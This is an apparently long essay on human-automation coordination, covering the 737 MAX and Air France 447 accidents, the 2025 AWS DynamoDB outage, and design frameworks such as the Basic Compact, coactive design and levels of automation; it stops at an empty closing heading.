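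On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 took off from Jakarta with 189 people on board. The left sensor read about 21 degrees higher than the right one, most likely because a repair shop had miscalibrated it. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose wheel left the runway and ran for most of the flight, and alerts showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. When the flaps were fully up, MCAS, which the crew did not know existed, trimmed the nose down for about ten seconds. The captain called for some flap again, which kept MCAS from operating. About two and a half minutes later the crew retracted the flaps, without any recorded discussion, and the nose-down commands resumed.

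MCAS then activated 21 times in just over five minutes. The captain kept reversing it with the trim switches and held the aircraft near 5,000 feet. He then asked the first officer, who had been working through a checklist, to take over. The first officer trimmed too little. Within 50 seconds the trim fell from 5.4 units to 0.3 (lower numbers mean more nose-down), and the force he needed on the control column eventually exceeded 100 pounds. The aircraft dived into the sea, killing everyone on board.

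Unlike the first officer in Norman's thought experiment, the captain had not mentioned that he was constantly correcting. KNKT could not determine whether he was unaware of how much he was trimming, was too busy to say so, or expected the first officer to notice. The first officer therefore took over without comment from the captain or feedback from the machine.

### What the crew could have known

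Boeing had proposed leaving MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the list of differences from the older 737, and the FAA agreed. Boeing reasoned that MCAS worked in the background and that crews would not normally encounter it. This reasoning is close to Norman's explanation of why feedback is missing.

The cockpit also lacked the "AOA DISAGREE" alert, which was part of the certified design and was meant to appear when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed. By mistake, the software enabled it only on aircraft with an optional angle-of-attack indicator, which Lion Air had not chosen. Boeing found the error after the MAX entered service, decided that it did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for a later software update.

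The missing alert may have mattered most on the ground. The evening before the accident, a different crew had flown the same aircraft from Denpasar to Jakarta with the same faulty sensor. KNKT thinks they would probably have logged the alert if it had appeared, and the engineer's instructions for that alert included a check of the sensor values. Instead, the captain reported a warning light and disagreements in airspeed and altitude. He left out the stick shaker and the trim problem, and the engineer's procedures did not lead him to the sensor.

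That earlier flight is also the closest comparison available. Its pilots knew nothing about MCAS either, and they landed safely. After 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, they disabled the electric trim with two cutout switches and then trimmed with a hand-turned wheel. They had some advantages. An engineer had told the captain about the sensor replacement, the captain gave control to the first officer, whose instruments were correct, and a third pilot in the cockpit warned that the aircraft was diving. So a crew could work out what to do without better feedback, but this one did so slowly and with help.

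When the stabilizer moves, it turns a trim wheel in the cockpit that pilots can see and hear. But KNKT notes that the stick shaker might have drowned out the sound, and that pilots who did not know about MCAS might have mistaken the movement for the normal operation of the speed trim system. The movement also did not look like that of a typical runaway stabilizer, which moves continuously, because MCAS stopped whenever the pilots trimmed. The trim wheel, like the turned control wheel in Norman's fuel leak case, was an accurate indicator that nobody interpreted for the crew.

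A plain message that MCAS was lowering the nose because of a high reading from the left sensor would have had a good chance of saving flight 610. The crew had about eight minutes between the first activation and the handover, and the captain could control the aircraft throughout. The main doubt is whether the crew would have noticed one more message, since KNKT found that the many alerts they already had concealed the actual problem.

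### The case that redundancy and certification failed

A critic can reasonably object that pilots should never have needed such a message. One faulty sensor should not have been able to make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. On this view, the accident was a failure of engineering and regulation, and better communication would only have helped the crew survive a design that should not have passed certification.

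KNKT's account of the certification supports this. Boeing classified an unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic", so it did not have to do the more rigorous failure analyses. Its simulator tests covered a movement of 0.6 degrees but not the later 2.5 degrees, and did not include repeated activations or the other alerts that a bad sensor would set off. Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations, but considered them no worse than a single one because they assumed pilots would trim each one out. KNKT concluded that a more severe classification should have ruled out reliance on a single sensor.

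Boeing's later changes also mostly limit what MCAS can do. MCAS now compares both sensors and stays inactive if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It activates only once for each high reading, and it can't command more than the pilots can counter by pulling on the column. The first change alone would have kept MCAS from activating on flight 610, regardless of what the crew knew. Boeing also committed to making the disagreement alert work on every MAX and to improving the manuals and training.

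The two readings are closer than they look, because the safety case for a single sensor depended on a wrong assumption about feedback. Boeing could classify the failure as "major" because it assumed that pilots would readily recognize it from the aircraft's path and the moving trim wheel, and would respond within about three seconds. In both Lion Air crews, a pilot pulled on the column quickly, but the crews did not consistently trim out the force, and the crew that survived took minutes to understand the problem. KNKT lists the design, the certification assumptions, the missing guidance and the missing alert among nine contributing factors.

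### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On March 10, 2019, a second 737 MAX crashed six minutes after taking off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. These pilots had information that the Lion Air crews lacked. The NTSB notes that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all MAX operators four months earlier. In its bulletin, Boeing described nose-down trim that lasted up to ten seconds and could return five seconds after a pilot released the trim switches, and told crews to use the cutout switches. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, regulators required airlines to pass on these instructions but did not require formal training.

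SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019* summarizes the official report. The left angle-of-attack sensor failed just after takeoff, and two MCAS activations lowered the trim from 4.6 units to 0.4. The pilots raised it to 2.3 with the electric switches. The stabilizer did not move when MCAS issued a third command, which indicates that the pilots had used the cutout switches as the bulletin instructed.

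But the cutout switches also disabled the pilots' own electric trim, so they had only the hand-turned wheel to correct an aircraft that was still badly out of trim. The engines were at takeoff thrust, and the speed rose past the 340-knot limit. The investigators concluded that turning the wheel would have taken too much force and time. For about two and a half minutes both pilots pulled on their control columns. They also called out "left alpha vane", the name of the faulty sensor. Then someone briefly used the electric trim twice and the stabilizer moved, so the electric trim must have been on again. Five seconds later MCAS lowered the nose for the last time.

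Disconnecting an autopilot removes its correction, as happened on China Airlines 006, but cutting out the stabilizer trim leaves the stabilizer at its last setting. When the Ethiopian crew cut out the trim, the stabilizer stayed where the automation had moved it.

Investigators disagree about whether the crew could have recovered. Ethiopia's investigators named MCAS as the only probable cause and called its activation unrecoverable. The NTSB, representing the United States as the country of manufacture, replied that the crew could have recovered by using more electric trim and less thrust. The BEA, France's accident investigation agency, also thought the crew's actions had contributed, including the captain's repeated attempts to engage the autopilot while the stick shaker was active. If the NTSB is right, the crew needed practice in reducing thrust, trimming fully, and only then cutting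 out the system. A bulletin can describe these steps, but pilots who have never practised them may not manage them with a stick shaker running.

The two accidents therefore give different answers about what would have helped. These are judgements about what might have happened:

| Change | Lion Air 610 | Ethiopian 302 |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors | No activation | No activation |
| Working disagreement alert | Might have explained the conflicting instruments, and might have led engineers to the sensor the night before | Little added, since the pilots identified the sensor |
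| Message that MCAS is trimming nose-down | Probably helpful, with about eight minutes to use it | Little added, since the pilots cut out the trim after two activations |
| A way to stop MCAS and keep electric trim | Helpful only if the crew knew to use it | Probably the most useful change to the controls |

Missing feedback explains much of the first accident. In the second, the difficulty of directing the automation mattered more, and that problem is part of Woods and Sarter's diagnosis but not of Norman's original one.

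### Air France flight 447

The crash of an Air France Airbus A330 on June 1, 2009 fits the diagnosis less easily. The aircraft was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected with a warning. The autopilot had not been masking a growing fault, and the aircraft was not already rolling or diving when it disconnected.

The pilots failed to apply the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and one of them made excessive control inputs. The BEA, quoted by FlightGlobal, attributed this to startle and "emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection", made worse by a lack of training in the delicate handling that high altitude requires. The pilots did not recognize that raising the nose was using up the aircraft's energy, and it stalled. The stall warning sounded more than 70 times while the aircraft fell at up to 11,000 feet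 a minute, according to AIN's *Air France 447 Probe Raises Questions about Stall Warning Ergonomics* (2012). The fall lasted about four minutes, and all 228 people on board died.

Bainbridge's account fits these facts better than Norman's because the pilots had to take over a task they had rarely practised. Critics of over-automation would also expect this and recommend more flying by hand.

Some of the feedback was still poor. The stall warning did not sound when the measured speed was below 60 knots, a design that the BEA wanted regulators to review, as Aviation Safety reports. The warning could therefore stop because the aircraft had slowed further, and start again when a pilot lowered the nose and regained speed. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have wrongly concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. The BEA also recommended a cockpit signal for when the flight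 director, which shows pilots where to steer, disengages and re-engages. Pilots flying Sarter and Woods's simulated approach were also slow to notice that guidance symbols had disappeared.

A defender of Norman could say that the crew received alarms when they needed an explanation, such as a message that the airspeed readings had failed and that they should hold a normal pitch and power setting. This is a reasonable design proposal, but no accident could count against the diagnosis if both silence and noise are taken as evidence for it. To make the claim testable, its defenders have to specify a message and the moment when a crew could have used it. On flight 447, the best moment was when the autopilot disconnected, while the aircraft was still flying normally. It is doubtful that the startled pilots would have absorbed the message, given how many stall warnings they did not act on.

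The Christian Science Monitor's *Lessons from Air France Flight 447 Rio-to-Paris crash* reports that the BEA's director, Jean-Paul Troadec, said the crew had not understood the situation, but that the same thing could have happened to another crew. His remarks count against blaming two or three individuals, but they don't show whether the remedy is better displays or better training.

### Software incidents

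Companies that run large websites and cloud services also rely on automation that acts without waiting for an instruction, for example by moving traffic between machines or restarting failed ones. The Verica Open Incident Database, or VOID, collects companies' public reports on outages. It had almost 10,000 incidents from just under 600 companies by its second annual report, according to Verica, the company that ran it.

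Nash (2024), in *Exploring the Unintended Consequences of Automation in Software*, presented the VOID's research, which used 189 reports to study what automation does in such incidents. People reportedly had to intervene in 75 percent of the cases that involved automation, which agrees with Bainbridge's point that automated systems still depend on people when something goes wrong.

But the 75 percent describes published incidents, and companies seldom publish reports on faults that their software fixed by itself in a few seconds. Suppose automation is involved in 1,000 faults, and people have to intervene in 100 of them. If the company publishes reports on 30 of those 100 and 10 of the other 900, people will have intervened in 30 of the 40 published cases, or 75 percent, but in only 10 percent of all the faults. These numbers are invented, and the real bias could be smaller. It could also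 be partly offset if some reports leave out work that engineers did by hand.

The figure also doesn't measure feedback. An engineer may have to intervene because a program can't handle a situation, even if the program reported the problem perfectly. To test Norman's explanation, researchers would need to know what the engineers could see, how long they took to understand it, and whether the automation had information that would have saved them time.

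### The Amazon outage of October 2025

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, disrupted DynamoDB, a database that many other services depend on. InfoQ (2025) quotes the company's finding that the root cause was a latent race condition, a defect where the result depends on the order in which separate processes finish. The defect was in the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system, which translates service names into the numerical addresses computers connect to.

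Several copies of a program called an Enactor apply plans that set out which addresses to use. According to AWS, one Enactor overwrote a newer plan with an older one. A second Enactor then deleted the older plan during its routine clean-up because it was many generations out of date. That plan was now active, so deleting it removed every address for the service in the region. The deletion also left the system in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan until people repaired it by hand.

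The clean-up was literal-minded in Woods's sense. Deleting very old plans is normally correct, but the program applied that rule in a situation where it was wrong. The automation was also strong, since it could disconnect a whole region's database without human approval.

It is less clear that silence caused the outage. The failure was obvious, because systems that needed a new connection immediately began to fail. The hidden step came earlier, when the old plan replaced the new one. A warning at that point would have helped only if an engineer could read it and respond before the clean-up ran. And a program that could detect that it was about to delete the active plan should simply not have deleted it, just as MCAS should have stayed inactive when its sensors disagreed.

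Feedback could have helped more after the deletion. The engineers then needed to know that the automation could no longer repair the addresses, so they would have to do it themselves rather than wait for the next update.

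## What must automation do to be a team player?

In the Amazon outage, engineers needed to know that the automation could no longer repair the addresses itself. People expect a human colleague in that position to say so. David Woods and several other researchers asked what else colleagues expect of one another, and how many of those expectations a machine could meet.

### Joint activity and common ground

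A senior anaesthetist returned to an operating theatre, glanced at the monitors and said "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the patient's heart was beating fast. The junior doctor who had stayed behind replied that this was "better than nice and bradycardic", or slow. The senior doctor learned from this reply that the heart had first slowed down and that the treatment had then sped it up too much, which was less dangerous in this operation. Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004), in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*, use the exchange to show how much people can leave unsaid when they already know the same things.

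Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and rely on when they work together. The idea comes from Herbert Clark's research on conversation, which he treated as one kind of joint activity, meaning work in which the parties' actions depend on one another. Two musicians playing the same piece in different rooms are not performing a duet, because neither is responding to the other. Klein, Woods and their colleagues extended Clark's account to relay races, motorway traffic and football teams. They concluded that people in a joint activity must be able to predict one another, maintain their common ground and redirect one another when conditions change.

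Some common ground exists before the work starts, such as training and knowledge of each other's habits. More comes from shared experience and from what everyone can currently see. Common ground also weakens over time, because people receive different information and interpret it differently. A typical breakdown begins when one person wrongly believes that another knows something. The other person doesn't know there is anything to ask about, and the first takes the lack of questions as confirmation.

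Klein and colleagues give an example from a flight simulator that bears on Norman's argument. Researchers gave an airline crew a fuel leak in one wing, modelled on a real event. The crew suspected a faulty gauge. The captain reasoned that a real leak would make one wing lighter, so he asked the first officer, who was flying, "Are you having any trouble?" The first officer said no, and the crew took another ten minutes to establish that the leak was real. When they watched the video afterwards, the first officer explained that the aircraft had been handling poorly, but he had said no because he was managing to keep it level. He had also assumed that the others knew about the leak.

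Norman had predicted that a first officer in this position would remark on the growing correction. This one compensated without mentioning it, much as the autopilot had, even when the captain asked. This was only one crew, and the captain's question was ambiguous, but the case suggests that talking is not enough unless it tells listeners what they are trying to find out.

### The Basic Compact

People who work together usually have an unspoken agreement to do the extra work that coordination takes, which Klein and colleagues call the Basic Compact. Each party accepts some setbacks to its own immediate goals, tries to repair misunderstandings, and tells the others before dropping out.

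Their example is a convoy of two cars. Bob doesn't know the way home from a party, but Alice does and is going in the same direction, so he follows her. Alice now can't speed through traffic or take a complicated shortcut. If a friend arranged the convoy and the two never spoke, Bob may see Alice turn down several side streets, decide that she is lost and go off on his own, while she circles back to look for him. If Alice and Bob agreed to the convoy directly, each owes the other a signal before leaving it.

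A machine makes no such promise, but it can behave in a way that would clearly breach the compact if a person did the same. The autopilot on Comair flight 3272, for example, disconnected at 45 degrees of bank without first warning the pilots that it was close to doing so.

A less visible breach occurred in the A320 simulations by Sarter and Woods. The pilots had entered several altitude limits for an approach to runway 24 left when air traffic control moved them to the parallel runway, 24 right. The limits still applied, but when a pilot entered the new runway, the flight computer deleted them, and the only sign was that two indications disappeared from the displays. Klein and colleagues report that four of the 18 experienced pilots never noticed or understood what had happened and 12 noticed too late to avoid breaking the limits, which leaves two who kept to them.

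A human colleague would have known that the runway change had nothing to do with the limits and would have kept them. The pilots assumed that the computer understood this too, but it had no record of why the limits were there and did not indicate that to the pilots.

### Ten challenges for designers

In a shorter article the same year, Klein, Woods and three colleagues turned these ideas into ten challenges for building an automated team player. The table groups the challenges by what they require of a design and applies each to a cockpit, mostly using problems from the accidents and studies already described.

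| The design must | Challenge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the agreement | 1. Basic Compact | The autopilot gives notice before it disconnects, while the pilot still has time to take the controls |
| Be easy to anticipate | 3. Predictability | Selecting a new altitude has the same effect however close the aircraft is to the old one |
| | 5. Status and intentions | The flight computer reports that it has deleted the altitude limits |
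| Take account of people | 2. Adequate models | The fuel computer works out from the crew's settings which tank should be emptying |
| | 6. Interpreting signals | The trim system stops when a pilot keeps reversing its commands |
| Accept direction | 4. Directability | The autopilot accepts a temporary limit on bank angle and keeps to it in every mode |
| | 7. Goal negotiation | When the aircraft can't meet both a speed limit and an altitude limit, the computer shows the conflict and the crew choose |
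| | 8. Collaboration | The crew can change one part of a planned descent while the computer keeps working on the rest |
| Limit the burden on people | 9. Managing attention | Routine messages wait until the crew have finished a checklist |
| | 10. Controlling costs | The computer reuses a value the crew have already entered instead of asking for it again |

These examples vary greatly in difficulty. A programmer could make the computer report deleted limits with a few lines of code, because the computer already has the information. Taking account of people is much harder. In 2004, Klein and colleagues pointed out that a website could find a traveller the shortest or fastest route but not the least confusing one, because that depends on which streets and landmarks the traveller already knows.

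Some of the demands also conflict. The better a machine adapts to the people around it, the harder it can be for them to predict. Suppose an autopilot learned that one captain likes to start descending early and began doing so without an instruction. Even though it had learned the captain's habit correctly, it would surprise the first officer. Klein and colleagues add that people may stop adjusting their own behaviour to a machine that keeps adjusting to them. A designer who treats the ten challenges as a checklist could therefore make the automation worse by meeting one more of them.

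### Between leaving it alone and taking over

Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, reduce the problem to observability and directability, which designers must build in from the beginning. Directability is how easily a person can redirect a machine's work without taking it over completely.

As China Airlines 006 showed, automation has poor directability when pilots can only choose between fully automatic and fully manual control. That choice also discourages small interventions. A pilot with a slight doubt about the automation must either ignore the doubt or take over all the flying, and many will reasonably wait until they are sure.

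A gentler handover would help too, and the masking model gives an idea of how much. In that model, an unopposed disturbance equal to the autopilot's full authority rolls the aircraft at 10 degrees a second. If the pilot disconnects the autopilot while it is using 60 percent of its authority, the aircraft starts rolling at 6 degrees a second. If the pilot then takes two seconds to respond, the bank changes by 12 degrees.

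Now suppose the autopilot withdraws its correction evenly over 20 seconds. After t seconds, the unopposed part of the disturbance is 0.6 × t/20 of the autopilot's authority, so the aircraft is rolling at 0.3 × t degrees a second. Over the first two seconds, the bank changes by only 0.6 degrees, and the pilot can feel the load increasing and take it over. A gradual handover doesn't replace a warning, though, because if nobody responds, the bank will have changed by 60 degrees after 20 seconds.

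Designers have options between the two extremes. A person can set a limit within which the machine keeps working, as with the Embraer 120's reduced-bank setting, although that setting lapsed too easily for crews to depend on. Klein and colleagues describe a more robust version for software agents, in which separate software enforces the limits. People can tighten or relax the limits while the agent is running, and a faulty agent can't bypass them.

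A person and a machine can also share control, with both acting on the controls at the same time, or trade it, with only one in charge at any moment. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022, *Shared control versus traded control in driving*) have debated this choice with each other in classrooms for ten years, which suggests that it has no obvious answer. Sharing keeps the driver involved and lets them feel what the machine is doing. But the two can also work against each other, as the pilots and the pitch trim did at Nagoya.

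When a machine follows a plan, a person can redirect it by changing the plan. They might pause it, go through it one step at a time, alter the next step, repeat a failed step or skip one. These controls suit tasks that can stop for a few seconds while the machine waits for an answer, such as a robot turning a valve, better than tasks that can't, such as an aircraft's descent.

### Turning the principles into a specification

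An engineer can't program "be a team player" directly. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) offers a method for turning that general idea into a list of things to build. It adds predictability to observability and directability, and it applies all three in both directions, so the machine must also be able to observe, predict and direct people.

The method starts by dividing a task into steps and listing the knowledge, skills and resources that each step requires. For each step, the designer considers who could perform it and who could help. The designer uses a colour to rate how well each possible performer could do the step alone: green for fully capable, yellow for less than perfectly reliable, orange for partly capable and red for not at all capable. The same colours have different meanings for helpers: red means that help is impossible, orange that the performer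 can't succeed without it, yellow that it would make the step more reliable, and green that it would make the step more efficient.

The last two ratings distinguish the method from simply dividing up the work. Johnson and colleagues separate hard dependencies, where one party lacks something it needs, from soft ones, where the parties could manage separately but do better together. A remark such as "I'm running late" helps with a soft dependency. Johnson's group has observed that good teams and great ones often differ in how well they handle soft dependencies.

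Their simplest example is a robot, built by Terry Fong, that could steer around obstacles but could not always tell whether it could drive through one. A person looking at a picture could usually tell. To use that help, the designer must ensure that the person can see the obstacle, that the robot reliably asks before it goes on, and that the answer changes what the robot does. Fong did this with a handheld computer that displayed a picture and a yes-or-no question. If nobody answered in time, the robot decided for itself.

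A longer example comes from the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams controlled a simulated humanoid robot over a network with a delay of at least half a second. In one task, the robot had to pick up a hose, attach it to a spigot and turn a valve. The table gives a simplified analysis of the first part, picking up the hose.

| Step | Who can do it | Who can assist | Observable | Predictable | Directable |
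|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find the hose | Operator | Robot, by sending video | The scene in front of the robot | The robot waits until it has a position for the hose | The operator marks the hose on the screen |
| Walk to it | Robot | Operator, by choosing where to stand, but not with balance | Where the robot's estimate of the hose's position has drifted | Where the robot will stop | The operator drags the mark back into place |
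| Position the hand | Either, but neither is fully reliable | The other party | Which positions the arm can reach | A preview of the arm before it moves | The operator drags the previewed arm |
| Check the grip | Operator | Robot, by supplying data for the view | The hand and hose from any angle | The robot shows the next action before taking it | The operator repeats or changes the grasp |

Each row led to a different decision. The operator could recognise the hose easily and more reliably than software could, so the team did not try to automate that task. Nobody could help the robot keep its balance across a half-second delay, so the team worked hard to make its walking dependable. The operator and the robot could each position the hand, and the team supported both methods in case one failed.

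The entry about checking the grip explains why the team's first attempt to automate the grasp completely was a mistake. Replaying a recorded sequence of successful movements failed repeatedly, because the robot could not tell whether it was holding the hose and the operator no longer had a chance to look. The team then let the operator play the recording one step at a time, with a preview of the next movement. That was better, but observability alone let the operator see each failure coming without being able to prevent it, and any error still meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could also change, repeat or skip a step.

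### Did it work?

The team, from the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC), won. Johnson and colleagues report that 26 teams from eight countries qualified and that IHMC scored 52 points out of 60, followed by Worcester Polytechnic Institute with 39 and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology with 34. IHMC's robot fell 12 times, as often as the runner-up's, so the team did not win simply by avoiding trouble.

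The teams had different programmers, operators and walking software, and any of these could account for some of the 13-point lead, so the competition did not isolate the effect of the design method. Other teams may also have given their operators a large role. Isolating the method's effect would require giving comparable teams the same robot and assigning the method to some of them at random.

Records from the five hose runs show how the intermediate controls helped. The operator used 50 recorded sequences and intervened in half of them. In an average run, the operator paused nine times to check a sequence and made seven corrections. Eight sequences still failed, but the team recovered each time. The operator gave 99 percent of arm commands by dragging the previewed arm and the remaining 1 percent by moving individual joints. Johnson and colleagues judge that three of the five runs would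 have failed without the joint commands.

A designer who looked only at how often people used each control would probably have removed the joint-by-joint one, but people needed it in the few situations that the easier method could not handle. The same reasoning applies to the hand-turned trim wheel on the 737 MAX, which the Ethiopian Airlines pilots needed even though crews almost never did.

### Can a machine enter into an agreement?

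A critic might accept all these design features and still object to the word "compact". Someone who enters an agreement understands it, has reasons to keep it and can feel bound by it. An autopilot has no immediate goals of its own to set aside for the crew.

Klein and colleagues largely concede this. They wrote in 2004 that no existing or foreseeable automation could enter fully into the kind of compact that people make. They could imagine software that took part in a limited way, as a young child can, but it would take things literally, anticipate poorly and miss nuances. They also discuss William Clancey, who rejects the words "teamwork" and "collaboration" for machines and prefers "assistant". He thinks true collaboration requires a kind of consciousness that lets the collaborator have a personal project and not merely a task. Klein and colleagues still use the words because they think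 the concepts can guide designers towards automation that causes fewer surprises.

That defence works only for the parts of the compact that a designer can translate into behaviour. A promise to give notice before dropping out can become a requirement that the autopilot warn the crew a set number of seconds before it disconnects. Engineers can test this without deciding what the autopilot understands. Groups of software agents already did something similar in 2004, notifying one another when one of them failed.

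Other parts of the compact are harder to apply to machines. People rely on a compact most when something unplanned happens, because a committed colleague will try to work out what the others need. A machine's list of required notices covers only the situations its designers thought of, which is the limit Norman reached with his special programs for fuel leaks. The binding agreement is therefore between the designers, who undertake that the machine will behave in certain ways, and the crew, who plan their work on that basis. When Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, the pilots could not have known how the system was meant to behave.

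### Shneiderman's case against the teammate metaphor

Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, thinks comparing computers to teammates misleads designers. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), he names Johnson and colleagues and replies that computers are not teammates, collaborators or "co-active partners". He wants computers to support human activity, reduce workload and leave people in control.

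In *Hitting the Books*, an excerpt from his later book, Shneiderman bases the objection on three differences between people and computers. Computers can't be legally or morally responsible, so calling one a teammate may blur who is accountable. They also have abilities that people lack, such as searching huge databases and using superhuman sensors, which designers may waste by imitating a human colleague. People supply creativity, including the ability to repair and extend their own tools. He also quotes Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who found that people treat a robot described as a teammate as if it were human and react badly when it disappoints them.

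His best example is a rescue robot whose designers had it describe its camera feed in text messages. A human scout would report in words, but the operator would have learned more, and faster, from the picture. He prefers terms such as "tele-bot" and "supertool", and points to a surgical robot that makes very precise movements while the surgeon guides it from a console.

The point about imitation is sound, but it is not an objection to what Johnson and colleagues built. Their operator worked mainly with a three-dimensional model that could be viewed from any angle, including angles where the robot had no camera. No human teammate could have offered such a model, which is very close to the information-rich display Shneiderman recommends. Klein and colleagues also warn against copying superfluous features of human teams, and compare doing so to insisting that aircraft flap their wings.

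In *No AI Is an Island*, Johnson and Vera (2019) define teaming as the knowledge, skills and strategies for managing interdependence, as when a musician who can play a piece alone learns to play it as a duet. This removes some of the disagreement, because the definition doesn't require a machine to look human, have feelings or accept blame. They argue mainly against designers who want to replace people, saying that people are often what makes the technology work. They cite a 2013 study in which airline pilots reported resolving a safety-critical situation on one flight in five. Most of those situations can't have come close to an accident, but the figure suggests that accident statistics leave out much of what pilots contribute.

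The concern about responsibility is harder to resolve by redefining "team player". If a hospital calls a program a team member, staff may assume that the program is responsible for checking a dose, whatever the designers meant by the term. The design method works without using such terms with staff, so this risk is a good reason to avoid them in manuals, training and advertising.

### The requirements without the metaphor

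The metaphor is most useful for raising questions early in a design. A designer who asks what a good first officer would have done about the altitude limits will quickly see that the computer should either keep them or report that it has deleted them. After writing this down, the designer no longer needs the comparison with a person. "The computer reports any limit it deletes" is a requirement that an engineer can build and a regulator can test, and Shneiderman would have no reason to object to it.

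Most of the ten challenges keep their substance when restated as plain requirements. Predictability becomes a requirement that the same input has the same effect, or that the display makes any difference obvious beforehand. Goal negotiation becomes a requirement to show when two settings conflict and let a person choose between them. Modelling people's intentions and interpreting their signals lose more, because the most useful behaviour in these areas depends on understanding a situation that nobody specified. A requirement can cover a pilot who trims repeatedly against the automation, but not every way a crew might show confusion.

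The metaphor also creates expectations among users, which can cause harm. The pilots in the runway study expected the computer to remember their limits because a colleague would have. When a machine behaves like a colleague in most respects, people have more reason to assume that it will in the rest. Designers can either meet the expectation or make it obvious that the machine will not meet it.

### What coordination costs

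Coordination takes time and attention. Klein and colleagues list time wasted waiting for another party, the effort of handing over, work done in the wrong direction before everyone hears about a change, and the difficulty of finding a fault when several parties could have caused it. For example, a 400-metre relay uses four runners. With 24, each runner would be fresher, but the team would lose more time passing the baton than it gained.

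Pausing for a person to check the automation's work is worthwhile on average if p × L is greater than c, where c is the length of the pause in seconds, p is the probability of an error that the check would catch, and L is the number of seconds the error would waste. Suppose an operator needs 15 seconds to check the robot's grip. If one grasp in ten is bad and a bad one wastes five minutes, the check saves 30 seconds on average, so it is worth making. If only one in a hundred is bad, it saves three seconds, which is less than it takes. When an error could kill someone, L has to represent much more than time, so even rare errors can justify the pause.

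*Managing the Hidden Costs of Coordination* (Maguire, 2019) describes how much of this work a software failure can create. Within ten minutes, the people responding to one incident had contacted 4,700 users, asked three other support teams for help and organised a group of ten. They had also proposed eight explanations and ruled out five of them in less than seven minutes. The coordination took a lot of effort, but a single engineer would have struggled to test so many ideas so quickly.

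Coordination is not worthwhile for some functions. Shneiderman gives airbags, anti-lock brakes and pacemakers as examples, because they must act before a person could respond. They need thorough testing and monitoring instead.

### The dispute over levels of automation

An older way of designing automation starts by deciding how much to automate. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank listed ten levels, from a person doing everything to a computer acting entirely alone. At one level in between, the computer acts unless a person vetoes the action in time. The 0 to 5 scale for self-driving cars follows the same pattern.

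Critics object that a level of automation doesn't specify what a designer should build. Two robots could both act after ten seconds unless the operator stops them, but one might show only a countdown while the other previews its movement and lets the operator adjust it. They are at the same level, but the second is far easier to direct. The hose task doesn't fit one level, since the operator found the hose, the robot balanced by itself, and either could position the hand. Shneiderman adds that a single scale implies that more automation must mean less human control, when a good design can provide a lot of both.

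Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan has said he never meant the levels as a prescription for design. Jamieson and Skraaning go further in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. They doubt that the existing data on human performance can support design decisions in complex workplaces, and they ask why the field remains attached to a model of questionable predictive value.

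David Kaber and Mica Endsley, who together published one of the best-known sets of levels of automation in 1999, defend a reduced role for levels. In *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, Kaber (2019) recommends using levels early in a project, when designers need to compare possible divisions of work and estimate their consequences. He recommends coactive design later, when engineers have a detailed plan of the work and then prototypes to test. On this view, the two approaches barely compete, because at the start of a project nobody knows enough about the machine to fill in a table like the one for the hose.

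Endsley's argument is more of a challenge to Norman and Woods. *Situation awareness and the future of automation* describes an "automation conundrum" in which operators become less likely to know what they need to know and be able to take over as a system gains more automation and becomes more reliable. Her oversight model, presented in *From Here to Autonomy*, treats the level of automation as one of several influences, along with the display, trust and monitoring. If she is right, the amount of automation matters in itself, and a very observable and directable system may still leave its supervisors less aware than they would be if they were doing the work.

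Poor feedback could produce part of this effect. Endsley lists it among the causes, alongside the shift to passive processing that she and Kiris had studied. To separate the two causes, researchers would have to vary the level of automation and the information people receive independently. If awareness fell with each higher level even when people had good information, designers would have to give them back some of the work as well as better displays. Coactive design allows for this, because a designer can assign a step to a person even when the machine could do it alone. But its colour ratings measure only how well each party can do a step, not whether doing it would keep the person alert enough to take over the next one.

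## What should automation tell its operator, and when?

A computer can easily report that it has deleted an altitude limit, because the deletion is a single event. When an autopilot gradually works harder, no single event triggers a report, so the designer has to decide how much effort is worth reporting, when to report it and how forcefully, given that the crew may be busy with something more important.

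### Changes, predictions and patterns

Woods and Sarter want new cockpit displays to be transition-oriented, future-oriented and pattern-based. A transition-oriented display shows events and changes as well as the current settings. At Bangalore, the label "open descent" showed the active mode but not the altitude selection that had triggered it. A future-oriented display shows what should happen next and when, so the crew can notice if it doesn't. A pattern-based display lets a pilot spot something abnormal at a glance, without reading and combining several numbers. For example, if the needles on four engine gauges normally point the same way, one that points elsewhere stands out.

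Woods and Sarter's example of a successful display is the moving map, which shows the aircraft and the route ahead in one picture. They consider vertical navigation much harder to display because it involves height and time as well as position on the map. For example, an aircraft descending at 2,000 feet a minute takes ten minutes to get from 31,000 feet to 11,000. If it has to cross a certain point at 11,000 feet and its ground speed is 420 knots, or 7 nautical miles a minute, it must start its descent 70 miles before that point. A tailwind that raises the ground speed to 480 knots increases that distance to 80 miles, even though the route on the map stays the same.

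Woods and Sarter expect a solution to include some kind of vertical profile, a side view of the flight that plots height against distance. The display would need to show the path the aircraft will fly in its current mode as well as the planned path. In the Boeing 747-400 simulator study, the aircraft was in a mode that would not start the planned descent. A side view of the plan alone would have shown a normal descent ahead, which might have reassured the pilots. A second line showing the aircraft staying level past the planned descent point would have revealed the problem in advance, even to pilots who did not know what the mode label meant.

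### Activity, difficulty, limits and intentions

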